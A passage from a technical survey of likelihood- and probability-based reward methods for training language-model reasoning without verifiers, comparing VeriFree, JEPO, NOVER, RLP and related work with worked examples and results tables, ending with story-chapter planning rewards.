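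Leaving out the subtraction lowered performance on TheoremQA by 2.7 points. The score without a thought is the same for every attempt at a question, so subtracting it doesn't change how the attempts compare. The benefit, if it isn't noise, therefore probably comes from the clipping, which gives the same reward to all thoughts that are worse than no thought. Yu and colleagues also drop questions on which all the attempts get similar rewards, and leaving out that step lowered performance by 2.9 points.

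### Taking logarithms, one thought at a time or as a group

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead aims to maximise the log-probability of the reference answer, as supervised fine-tuning does, while letting the policy think first. The probability of the answer is then an average over all the thoughts the policy might write. If it writes thoughts A and B equally often, the average is 0.35, and the quantity to maximise is ln 0.35, or −1.05.

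A real policy could write far too many thoughts to average over. The simplest substitute is to give each thought its own log-probability as a reward:

R = ln π(y* | x, z)

Thought A earns −0.51 and thought B earns −2.30, for an average of −1.41. This is lower than −1.05 because the logarithm falls steeply as probability approaches zero. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Training on individual log-probabilities therefore raises a lower bound on the real goal, and the bound is loose when some thoughts work much better than others.

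The method of Tang and colleagues is called JEPO, short for Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimization. Its better version averages the probabilities over a group of n thoughts before taking the logarithm:

group bound = ln [ (π(y* | x, z₁) + … + π(y* | x, zₙ)) / n ]

For a group containing A and B, this is ln 0.35, exactly the goal. A group of two might also contain A twice or B twice, so the average over many groups is −1.23, which is closer to the goal than −1.41. The average gets closer to the goal as the group size increases.

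The whole group shares this one number, so the training code calculates each thought's credit by subtracting the value the bound would have without that thought. Without A, only B remains and the bound falls to ln 0.1, so A gets a credit of 1.25. Without B, it rises to ln 0.6, so B gets −0.54. With separate log-probabilities, the same comparison would give +1.79 and −1.79. The group bound penalizes a bad thought less when another thought in the group has succeeded, which should leave the policy freer to explore.

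Yu and colleagues found that they had to average over tokens when answers were long, but Tang and colleagues found that dividing the log-probability by the answer's length stopped JEPO from working on mathematical proofs. Their explanation is that JEPO is designed to make the whole answer more likely, and dividing by length changes that objective.

### Better thoughts and supervised fine-tuning in one update

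A change in the policy's weights can raise the expected log-probability in two ways. The policy may write useful thoughts more often, or it may give the reference answer a higher probability after the thoughts it already writes. The gradient, which is the direction of change that raises the objective fastest, has a term for each:

∇ E[ln π(y* | x, z)] = E[ ln π(y* | x, z) ∇ ln π(z | x) + ∇ ln π(y* | x, z) ]

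E is the average over thoughts sampled from the policy. The first term is reinforcement learning, with the log-probability minus a baseline as the reward. The second term is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, with the thought in the context. Without thoughts, only the second term would remain.

VeriFree's gradient also has two terms, but it multiplies the supervised one by the probability of the answer. For thoughts A and B, before any further scaling, the weights are as follows:

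| Objective | Reinforcing A | Reinforcing B | Fine-tuning after A | Fine-tuning after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Separate log-probabilities | +1.79 | −1.79 | 1 | 1 |
| Group bound (JEPO) | +1.25 | −0.54 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

With separate log-probabilities, the policy is trained to say "no salt" as strongly after the thought about the broken oven as after the thought about the road. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this teaches bad reasoning. In their example, a thought concludes that there are 7 apples when the answer is 6, and fine-tuning with a fixed weight trains the model to write 6 anyway. This objection is weaker against the group bound, which weights A six times as heavily as B, as VeriFree does.

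The group bound still differs from VeriFree on hard questions. If the answer had a probability of 0.006 after thought A and 0.001 after thought B, all of VeriFree's weights would be a hundred times smaller and the policy would learn almost nothing. The other two rows would not change, because they depend only on the ratio between the probabilities. A log-probability reward is therefore still informative when every thought leaves the answer very unlikely. But the weights of the group bound's supervised term always add up to 1, so that term fine-tunes the policy just as strongly even if all its thoughts are useless.

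Experiments suggest that the best weight for the supervised term depends on the type of answer. On short mathematical answers, Tang and colleagues got the best results with a weight of 0.01 or less, because at higher weights the policy tended to memorise answers regardless of its reasoning. On proofs, they needed a weight of about 1. They suggest that the chain of thought for a short-answer question usually contains the answer already, whereas for a proof it is only an outline, and the policy still has to learn to write the proof.

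Other methods drop the supervised term. RLPR reinforces only what the policy itself wrote, and Gurung and Lapata do the same in their work on chapters of novels.

### Ranking the attempts by perplexity

*NOVER* (2025) describes a method for any dataset of prompts and good responses. It starts from the perplexity of the reference answer, with an additional factor for the length of the thought:

P = exp( −ln π(y* | x, z) / (n × N) ), where N = 1 + ln(number of tokens in the thought)

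Here n is the number of tokens in the reference answer. If thoughts A and B are both 20 tokens long, N is 4.0, and the perplexity is 1.07 for A and 1.33 for B. Lower perplexity is better, so A scores better.

The training code then ranks the attempts by perplexity and uses only the ranks to set the reward. For questions with a definite answer, the best attempt in the group gets 1 and the rest get 0. For open-ended tasks, the reward falls in equal steps from the best attempt to the worst, so A would get 1 and B would get 0.5. The researchers chose ranks because perplexity improvements varied so much in size between examples that training became unstable. Ranks prevent one unusual example from dominating an update, but they also make a small difference in perplexity affect the reward as much as a large one.

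The factor N is meant to correct a length bias, but it favours long thoughts. A 200-token thought that gave "no salt" a probability of only 0.5 would have a perplexity of 1.06 and score better than thought A. A separate efficiency reward counteracts this by giving each attempt a bonus for every other attempt that was both longer and worse.

The scorer is a copy of the policy whose weights move a tenth of the way towards the policy's current weights every 100 steps. Scoring takes about 5% of the training time, because reading text is much faster than writing it.

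### Scoring the answer the policy gave

All these rewards ignore what the policy itself would answer. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, bring the policy's answer back in without a program or a second model to check it. They ask how likely the policy would be to give the reference answer, given that it has given the answer a. In practice, they estimate this from the group of thoughts:

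R(a) = Σ π(a | x, zⱼ) π(y* | x, zⱼ) / Σ π(a | x, zⱼ)

The sums run over all the thoughts in the group. The formula is a weighted average of the reference answer's probabilities, in which a thought counts for more if it was likely to lead to a. Suppose the policy has three possible answers about the bakery:

| Answer | Probability after A | Probability after B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no salt" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
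| "it ran out of salt" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| "a broken oven" | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

"It ran out of salt" earns as much as the reference answer because both answers come from the same chains of thought in the same proportions. An exact-match reward would have given it 0. The policy gives the three answers 35%, 17.5% and 47.5% of the time, and the average reward is 0.35, the same as under exact match. Xiao and colleagues prove that the two averages are always equal. The reward moves credit from the reference wording to answers that tend to come from the same chains of thought.

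The same chains of thought can make two answers likely even when the answers don't mean the same thing. In one training example, the question was how many multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3. The correct answer, 14, scored 0.752, and the wrong answer 13 scored 0.313. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to 13 being numerically close to 14, but the formula doesn't include numerical distance. It gave 13 credit because thoughts that made 13 likely also made 14 likely. This partial credit may be reasonable for a small slip, but it also rewards the policy for a wrong answer that a simple program would have rejected.

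### Results on questions with short answers

Three of the papers trained models on versions of WebInstruct, a collection of questions with reference answers from many subjects. Each compared its reward with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier model that other researchers had trained to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Two also compared their rewards with a rule-based program.

| Reward | Starting model | Tests | Before training | With program | With verifier | With new reward |
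|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | – | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| VeriFree | Qwen3-4B-Base | MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | – | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| VeriFree | Qwen3-8B-Base | MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | – | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| RLPR | Gemma2-2B-it | four general tests | 24.3 | 32.4 | – | 33.8 |
| RLPR | Llama3.1-8B-Inst | four general tests | 40.5 | 44.4 | – | 48.5 |
| RLPR | Qwen2.5-7B | four general tests | 44.9 | 54.7 | 54.8 | 56.1 |
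| Conditional Expectation Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | six tests | 30.8 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 48.7 |
| Conditional Expectation Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | six tests | 38.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 52.3 |

These results show that probability-based rewards can replace a verifier on short answers. They are much weaker evidence that the new rewards are better, since most of the leads are between half a point and two points. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, even a crude reward for exact matches alone raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 38.9 to 49.5, which was most of the best method's gain.

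Each paper also reported better results for its own method. VeriFree matched or beat the verifier in its original paper, but scored lower than the verifier when other teams tested both. Yu and colleagues measured 52.6 for VeriFree on Qwen2.5-7B, below the scores for both the program and the verifier. Xiao and colleagues found that VeriFree did worse than exact matching on both of their models, even though the two rewards are equal on average. Implementation may explain some of this. With a smaller model, Yu and colleagues found that VeriFree lost 8 points under one of three wordings of the training prompt. Researchers at Meta later compared several of these rewards under a single setup, which is a fairer way to rank them.

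Yu and colleagues tested more directly how well the rewards recognise good answers. They had people mark responses to 50 general questions and 50 mathematical ones, then measured how often each reward scored a correct response above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.5. On general questions, the program scored only 0.61, mostly because it rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, and the verifier scored 0.69. The average token probability did better than both, even when computed by a model with only half a billion parameters. On mathematics, the program already scored 0.95, leaving little room for improvement.

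Tang and colleagues tested JEPO mainly on mathematics, where a program can check the answers, which favored reinforcement learning with the program. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The version of JEPO with the group bound scored about as well on test problems as reinforcement learning with the program, and slightly better at the larger size. They then used a harder collection in which at least 40% of the answers were in forms the program could not handle. JEPO could learn from the whole collection, and it did slightly better when a judge model also assessed the answers. On proofs, JEPO made unseen reference proofs more probable than supervised fine-tuning did. Tang and colleagues did not assess the proofs that the models wrote, so this result does not show whether the models got better at proving things.

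*NOVER* covers the widest range of tasks, including social reasoning, translation and short stories. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 31.1, or 34.6 when prompted to reason. It averaged 38.9 after supervised fine-tuning and 47.3 after *NOVER* training. This comparison is informative because both methods used the same small training sets, often just 2,000 examples. The developers' own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 46.4. A judge model graded the open-ended answers.

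Supervised fine-tuning beat NOVER on one task, scoring 29.7% to NOVER's 23.4%. In this task, the model reads a conversation and answers questions about what the characters think. Some questions have false premises, such as asking what a character thought of a film when that character had missed the discussion of it. The model almost never refused to answer on its own, so NOVER had almost no refusals to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning teaches refusal directly by training the model to copy reference answers, but NOVER has no supervised term.

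### Thinking before the next token of a document

*RLP* brings the log-probability reward back to ordinary documents, where the policy writes a thought before predicting the next token. The reward for the thought is:

R = ln p(next token | text, thought) − ln p̄(next token | text)

The second probability, p̄, comes from a baseline copy of the model that predicts the token without a thought. After each update, the copy's weights move 0.1% of the way towards the current model's weights. The reward is positive when the thought makes the token more likely than it is under the baseline. If the next token had the same probabilities as "no salt", thought A would earn ln 0.6 − ln 0.2 = 1.10 and thought B would earn −0.69.

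The NVIDIA researchers used a slowly updated copy of the model as the baseline because the improving model would move too far from a frozen one. They expected that using the current model as its own baseline would shrink the difference towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies. By their published formulas, however, the baseline has no effect on what the policy learns, because it is the same for all 16 thoughts at a position and the update uses only each thought's difference from the group's average. Thought A gets an advantage of 1.79 with or without the baseline, as it did with separate log-probabilities. RLP is in effect the first term of the log-probability gradient, applied to one token. The baseline can still show developers whether thinking helps. But if all 16 thoughts make the prediction worse, training reinforces the least harmful ones. The researchers defend this because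 it still raises the average reward.

A plain probability reward would be biased towards the most common continuation, as the match reward is, because the two have the same average. RLP avoids this bias by using log-probabilities, as pretraining does, so it can reward a thought that narrows the continuation down to a few sensible options.

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman et al., 2024) had already used this kind of reward. Its model wrote a short thought after every token of ordinary text, and training reinforced the thoughts that made the following tokens more probable than other thoughts did. RLP uses far longer thoughts, up to 2,048 tokens, and in the experiments the policy was trained on only one randomly chosen token per document. With a limit of 512 tokens, the trained model averaged 24.7, worse than the untrained model's 34.0. With a limit of 2,048, it averaged 42.2, and doubling the limit again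 added almost nothing.

The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and a billion tokens of papers, textbooks and question-and-answer pairs from the web. RLP raised the model's average on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it to 30.9. All three versions then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics. The RLP model finished at 42.5, the model with extra pretraining at 39.9 and the original at 39.3.

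Comparing RLP with ordinary pretraining on equal amounts of text favors RLP, because writing thoughts takes a lot of extra computation. The researchers therefore also compared them with equal computation, using 170 million tokens for RLP and 6 billion, 35 times as many, for ordinary pretraining. RLP still scored higher, 43.4 to 38.0. This partly answers Ord's argument about inefficiency, at least for a small model and for text chosen to teach reasoning. RLP also scored higher than Reinforcement Pre-Training, 43.4 to 41.7 on the same text and 42.9 to 35.7 with equal computation.

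RLP on only 250 million tokens raised the average score of Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a 12-billion-parameter model, from 42.8 to 61.3. Much of that gain probably came from giving usable answers more often. Before RLP, the model had trained on 20 trillion tokens but scored 24.2 on MMLU-Pro, below the 28.2 of the much smaller Qwen model. After RLP, its score on one set of competition problems fell from 70.6 to 57.2. When the versions with and without RLP were both given the same further training, the RLP version's lead in average score shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8.

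## Why probability rewards work on short answers and stall on long ones

Most tests of probability-based rewards used answers of a few words. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues at Meta, 2026) also compared these rewards on long answers. In its experiments, all the rewards worked on short answers. On long answers, the best only matched supervised fine-tuning, and they did so by training the policy to stop producing a chain of thought.

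### The rewards under one setup

The researchers trained two small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, on four datasets. MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000) contain mathematics problems with short answers. Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with responses, and NuminaProof, a set of theorems with written proofs, have about 50,000 examples each and mostly long answers.

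They compared six rewards:

- a match reward, which gave 100 points for the exact answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for anything else (short answers only)
- the probability of the reference answer, as in VeriFree
- the average probability of its tokens, as in RLPR
- its log-probability
- its log-probability divided by its length
- JEPO's group bound

Another baseline was supervised fine-tuning without a chain of thought. The policy generated 32 thoughts per question on the short-answer sets (4 in the runs that included JEPO) and 4 on the long-answer sets. The training code scored each thought relative to the others' average score. All the probability-based rewards kept the supervised term.

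### Short answers: equal success, different confidence

The table shows two of the four combinations of model and short-answer dataset. "Greedy" is the percentage of correct answers when the model always takes its most probable token, and "sampled" is the percentage when it picks tokens according to their probabilities (temperature 1). Perplexity is measured on the reference answer.

| Training | Llama, MATH: greedy | Sampled | Perplexity | Qwen, DeepScaleR: greedy | Sampled | Perplexity |
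|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 | 14.0 | 11.0 | 13.1 |
| Match reward | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 | 38.3 | 38.6 | 34.9 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 15.3 |
| Average probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 | 39.2 | 28.8 | 2.3 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 | 37.9 | 25.8 | 1.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 2.1 |

With greedy decoding, the choice of reward hardly matters. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that every probability-based reward beat the match reward, but the log-probability reward scored slightly lower than it on DeepScaleR with Qwen. Each score is an average of only two training runs. Supervised fine-tuning does badly because it teaches the model to answer without reasoning first.

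The perplexities differ much more. Suppose the policy is nearly certain of a wrong answer and gives the right one a probability of 0.01. If that probability falls to 0.0001, the probability reward drops by only 0.0099, but the log-probability reward drops by 4.6. Log-probability training therefore teaches the policy to leave some probability on every plausible answer, while the other two rewards barely discourage overconfidence. With the match reward, Qwen's success on DeepScaleR nearly tripled, but its perplexity rose from 13.1 to 34.9 because it gave the right answer almost no chance when it was wrong.

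The same caution helps explain the poor results with sampling. Suppose the policy's reasoning leaves a 70% chance that the answer is 33 and a 30% chance that it is 31. A policy trained to match those odds is right 70% of the time with greedy decoding, but only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time with sampling. A probability reward favours putting all the probability on 33, which is right 70% of the time with either method and does no harm when only one answer is correct. Sampling can also pick a bad token in the chain of thought and derail the calculation, so the gap between greedy decoding and sampling probably has more than one cause.

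Tang and colleagues earlier found the plain log-probability reward weaker than their group bound, JEPO, on MATH, but they sampled at temperature 1 in all their tests. In the Meta runs with four thoughts per question, JEPO beat the plain reward by 3.5 to 6 points with sampling, but the two were close with greedy decoding.

### The probability of a 200-token answer

After training on the proofs, Llama predicts unseen reference proofs with an average log-probability of about −1.11 per token. That is respectable, since it corresponds to a perplexity of 3.04. For a proof of 200 tokens, however, the total is 200 × −1.11 = −222, and the probability of the whole proof is

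e⁻²²² ≈ 10⁻⁹⁶

Now suppose one thought is much better than the others and raises the average log-probability to −1.01 per token. The total becomes −202 and the probability about 10⁻⁸⁸. The proof is now roughly 500 million times more probable, which raises the log-probability reward by 20, but the probability reward is still indistinguishable from zero.

Both parts of the probability reward's update shrink on long answers, because the supervised term is also multiplied by the probability of the answer. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, could in principle scale the differences back up. But ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer would round all these rewards to zero unless the code prevented it. Even with exact arithmetic, the best thought in each group would have a reward so much larger than the rest that differences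 among the others would have almost no effect on the update.

The experimental results match the calculation. On proofs, the probability reward left both models' perplexity unchanged. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise describes log-probabilities as more practical for long references.

### Long answers: the thoughts disappear

Log-probability rewards avoid the vanishingly small values that probability rewards take on long answers, and they improve prediction of those answers. The table gives the perplexity of unseen reference answers, with the average chain-of-thought length in brackets. The length includes formatting tokens, so a length of 5 means the chain of thought is empty.

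| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
| Probability | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |
| Average probability | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| Log-probability | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |
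| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |

With the log-probability reward, Llama's thoughts about proofs shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, which leaves room for perhaps three words. Its perplexity ended up the same as with supervised fine-tuning. This is expected, because once the thought is empty, only the supervised term in the update still has an effect, so the training amounts to supervised fine-tuning that uses more compute.

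On Alpaca, the probability reward improved Qwen but made Llama worse. Alpaca includes some short answers, and these probably supplied the only rewards large enough to learn from.

These figures measure how well the models predict existing answers, not the quality of the answers they would write. Two other papers used judge models to assess quality. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, the average-probability reward scored 27.5 on open-ended benchmarks with a 3-billion-parameter model, against 26.7 for supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 36.7 and 36.3. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) includes a baseline that rewards thoughts by the probability they give to an expert's answer. On poetry, this reward raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score only from 36.4 to 38.0, while supervised fine-tuning reached 55.1. The paper's own method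 reached 67.7, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

### Three failed remedies

On the short-answer sets, the thoughts also shrank early in log-probability training, but then grew back to 300 tokens or more. To look for the cause, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had the untrained Llama write 1,000 thoughts for each of 100 questions. Within a given question, the reference answer tended to be less probable after longer thoughts. This within-question correlation is the one that matters, because training compares thoughts about the same question. When they pooled all the proofs, the correlation was slightly positive but close to zero. With plain probabilities on MATH, the within-question correlation was slightly positive, and the thoughts did not shrink.

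This explains why the thoughts start to shrink, but not why they recover on mathematics problems and never on proofs. The researchers tried three ways to keep them:

1. A length reward took away a fixed amount for every token by which a thought fell short of a threshold, which they set between 100 and 500 tokens. They chose the amount to cancel what the policy had gained by shortening its thoughts in the first 40 steps.
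2. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model (a KL penalty) discouraged the policy from abandoning its usual long thoughts.
3. A warm start prepared the model before reinforcement learning. It practised predicting reference answers that came after its own thoughts, without any training on the thoughts themselves.

The length reward and the penalty kept the thoughts long but made the reference answers less probable. After the warm start, the thoughts settled at 100 to 200 tokens, and perplexity stayed close to that of supervised fine-tuning with the same amount of computation, but did not beat it. So keeping the thoughts would not have helped the policy at this scale of training.

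### Why thinking did not help

One of the researchers' hypotheses is that long thoughts take longer to train. A single reward covers every token of a thought, and it is harder to tell which of 400 tokens helped than which of 10. Short thoughts would then lead early, and long ones would catch up later, as they did on the mathematics problems. The researchers raise two objections. The probability reward caused no dip on mathematics, and the length reward should have given long thoughts time to catch up. The first objection seems weak, because longer thoughts were at no disadvantage to begin with under plain probabilities. The second is stronger, although it depends on whether the runs were long enough.

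They also considered that the supervised term might overpower the reinforcement of good thoughts. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes a similar effect in ordinary fine-tuning, where training on answers without reasoning quickly made models lose the habit of reasoning. In the Meta experiments, however, the supervised term always came after a thought. Reasoning can also collapse without a supervised term. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on subjective grading tasks sharply shortened the reasoning after about 70 steps, because guessing the label directly earned as much reward or more. The common factor seems to be that thinking did not help the models do better on their training objective.

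A third hypothesis is that the model does its reasoning as it writes the answer. A language model runs a full pass of computation for every token, so a long answer gives it many chances to work things out in its internal layers. An answer such as "33" gives it almost none, so the model has to reason beforehand. This hypothesis fits all four datasets, but the datasets differ in more than answer length. The researchers suggest testing it on answers of intermediate length.

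A simpler explanation is that the training code computes the probability of each token in a reference proof with all the earlier reference tokens in the model's context. Suppose the theorem is that there are infinitely many primes, and the reference begins by assuming that there are finitely many, multiplying them together and adding 1. Given that sentence, a competent model can predict where the proof is going, even if its thought contained no plan. A plan could have helped only with the first few tokens, and a plan for a different valid proof would have made even those less probable.

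Meta's data supports this. The models trained with the probability reward kept their long thoughts on proofs, so we can use them to measure how much the choice of thought matters there. For Llama, averaging over 32 thoughts instead of using one raised the log-probability per token only from −1.286 to −1.285 on proofs, compared with −1.97 to −1.32 on MATH. The choice of thought made a large difference to a short answer and very little to the average token of a proof.

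### A few hard tokens among many easy ones

A useful thought can still lower the total score. Suppose 10 tokens of a 200-token answer depend on reasoning, and a good thought raises the probability of each from 0.1 to 0.5. The other 190 tokens are easy, with a probability of 0.9 each, but the thought sits between the question and the answer, which lowers each of them to 0.81. The log-probability rises by 10 × ln 5 = 16.1 on the hard tokens and falls by 20.0 on the easy ones. The net change is −3.9, so training discourages the thought. The average-probability reward penalizes it even more heavily, because the easy tokens lose 17.1 in total probability and the hard ones gain only 4.0.

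The drop in probability on the easy tokens is a made-up figure, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues did observe that the untrained model predicted reference answers better directly after the question than after a chain of thought.

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) had already raised the question of how to combine the probabilities of hundreds of tokens into a reward that reflects the quality of the reasoning. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving more weight to hard tokens. Its most successful version weights each token by −ln p, where p is the token's probability when no thought precedes it. In the example, hard tokens get a weight of 2.3 and easy ones 0.105, so the thought gains 9.2 and loses only 1.8.

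They trained three base models on 200,000 instructions and responses from the *Tulu 3* collection, with no examples of reasoning. The table gives average scores on nine tests, and they used their own versions of the earlier rewards.

| Training | Llama, 3B | Mistral, 7B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.4 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| Log-probability | 34.1 | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Probability | 35.2 | 45.1 | 48.1 |
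| Average probability | 35.7 | 43.7 | 50.8 |
| Average weighted by −ln p | 39.9 | 46.3 | 56.2 |

With the average-probability reward, the thoughts of both Llama models became short and repetitive, much as in the Meta study, but they stayed long when the reward weighted the tokens. Even a 3-billion-parameter model can therefore avoid the collapse. A related version, with weights of 1/p, also made the hardest tokens of the reference answers up to 15% more probable than supervised fine-tuning did, which is direct evidence that thoughts can help predict difficult tokens.

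The higher test scores are weaker evidence about open-ended text. On grade-school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.0 with supervised fine-tuning and 76.0 with weighted tokens. On IFEval, which checks whether responses follow instructions, its score rose only from 58.3 to 59.0, and the 3-billion-parameter model lost two points. The probability reward did better here than the vanishing-probability calculation suggests. Wang and colleagues rescaled the rewards within each group, and short answers in the collection may have supplied much of the signal.

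*OPERA* (2026) rewards individual steps instead. A step in which the policy reconsiders its reasoning earns credit only if it makes the reference response more probable. Each further success earns less, so the policy gains little by padding its reasoning.

### More training and larger models

The main evidence against Meta's result is that models trained with JEPO predicted unseen proofs better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues held out a tenth of their 58,088 proofs for testing. JEPO did better at both 8 and 70 billion parameters, both when the methods were compared after the same number of passes through the data and when they were compared at the end of training.

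The two studies used similar proofs but very different training. Tang and colleagues used 128 theorems per update for the smaller model, against 8 in the Meta experiments, and a learning rate 25 times lower. Kwiatkowski and colleagues estimate that Tang's team also trained for about ten times as long, and they accept that JEPO may work on long answers with far more computation. Their own results offer very weak evidence for this. Among the rewards that improved prediction on proofs, JEPO kept the longest thoughts, at 34 tokens with Llama, and it beat supervised fine-tuning there by 0.002 per token.

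Comparing by passes through the data favours JEPO, because it writes and scores four thoughts for every proof and so does much more computation per pass. Much of the improvement also came from the supervised term. When Tang and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model without it, the model improved more slowly and levelled off at a worse score. Better thoughts may still explain JEPO's remaining lead over supervised fine-tuning.

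Tang and colleagues measured only likelihoods on proofs, but the more recent *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's own answers. Its baselines included a version of VeriFree that used a per-token likelihood instead of the vanishing product. Training used hard mathematics problems with full solutions written by a Gemini model. The likelihood reward raised accuracy on unseen problems from 41.6% to 46.1%, slightly above the 44.1% for a match reward, while supervised fine-tuning on the solutions lowered it to 26.4%. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the model trained with the likelihood reward scored 56.9%, and the model trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 9.8%.

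A likelihood reward can beat supervised fine-tuning by a wide margin in accuracy on new problems. The starting model already reasoned well, and training it to copy someone else's solutions damaged that ability, as next-token training on published solutions had done in Dong and colleagues' experiments. The advantage shrank as solutions got longer. On synthetic problems, the likelihood reward raised accuracy from 13.4% to 82.8% when solutions had 8 steps, but only from 5.6% to 12.6% when they had 16. Rewarding each intermediate result brought accuracy on the 16-step problems to 41.5%.

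### When reasoning helps to predict text

Training on held-out text depends on reasoning making the text easier to predict, and it does for short mathematical answers. With reasoning and a log-probability reward, Llama's perplexity on MATH was 2.2, compared with 2.6 for supervised fine-tuning without reasoning, and its success rate with greedy decoding was three times as high.

The premise that reasoning beforehand makes the text easier to predict is doubtful for a long answer as a whole. Most tokens of an essay or a proof follow from the ones just before them, so a thought written in advance adds little. The premise is more plausible for the minority of tokens where the author makes a choice or reaches a result. This would also explain why *RLP* got good results from ordinary documents, since it rewards each thought for its effect on a single token, and easy tokens cannot dilute the benefit.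 But reasoning cannot help predict hard tokens that the author could have chosen freely.

The policy also needs information that the text does not soon reveal. Gurung and Lapata found that trained plans made the next chapter of a novel more probable, so length alone cannot explain why probability rewards stall.

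## Predicting the next chapter of a novel

A written plan can make a 2,500-token chapter of a novel easier to predict. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a policy to plan the next chapter of a recent book. They rewarded each plan according to how much it helped a frozen model predict the author's actual chapter. People who compared the resulting chapters tended to prefer them to chapters written without a plan from the trained policy. But training on this reward also led the policy to fill its plans with vague remarks that would fit almost any chapter.

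### From story notes to a plan

Novelists often sketch the whole story first and then plan each chapter before writing it. Gurung and Lapata imitated this by giving the policy about 6,400 tokens of notes for each chapter:

- a sketch of the whole book, including what happens later
- a summary of the story so far
- character sheets for the three main characters
- the full text of the previous chapter
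- a synopsis of the next chapter, averaging 154 tokens

The synopses came from SuperSummary, a study-guide website. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, condensed the site's chapter summaries into the sketch and the story so far, and wrote the character sheets from the book's text.

The policy reasons about these notes and ends with a plan, a paragraph describing how the next chapter will unfold. A second model, the generator, then writes the chapter from the notes and the plan. The generator is a copy of the policy from before training, and its weights never change. It also serves as the scorer.

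The researchers bought 30 novels published in or after 2024, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them. They used 22 books for training, four for validation and four for testing. After they removed the first and last two chapters of each book and any chapters that were very short or very long, 1,004 chapters remained for training and 181 for testing. Most experiments used a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters.

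### Measuring how much a plan helps

The generator reads the real next chapter twice, once after the notes alone and once after the notes and the plan. The likelihood gain is the percentage by which the plan lowers its perplexity:

gain = (1 − perplexity with the plan ÷ perplexity without the plan) × 100%

Suppose the perplexity is 12.0 without the plan and 11.8 with it. The gain is (1 − 11.8 ÷ 12.0) × 100%, or 1.67%. This number is small because it reflects an average over every token in the chapter. The log-probability rises by about 0.017 per token, or 42 over 2,500 tokens, which makes the whole chapter roughly 10¹⁸ times as probable. *RLP* makes the same comparison for a single token. Averaging per token also prevents the reward from vanishing on long texts, which was a problem with VeriFree's reward.

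Gurung and Lapata call this approach Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement, or VR-CLI. They convert the gain into one of four rewards. A plan earns 0 if its gain is below 0.05%, 0.5 if it is at least 0.05% but below 1%, 0.9 if it is at least 1% but below 2%, and 1 if it is 2% or more. GRPO then compares the plans for the same chapter. The researchers used 16 plans per chapter, but four are enough to show the effect:

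| Perplexity with the plan | Gain | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.04 | −0.33% | 0 | −1.52 |
| 11.95 | 0.42% | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 11.80 | 1.67% | 0.9 | +0.76 |
| 11.70 | 2.50% | 1 | +1.02 |

The second plan helped, but training discourages it because the other plans for that chapter helped more.

The thresholds matter most at the start of training. In preliminary tests, the untrained model's plans had an average gain of −0.06%, meaning they made the real chapters slightly harder to predict on average. If the reward were the raw gain, training would begin by reinforcing the least harmful plans, which might be the least informative ones. With thresholds, all harmful plans get a reward of 0, and only helpful plans can get more.

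### Why the policy kept reasoning

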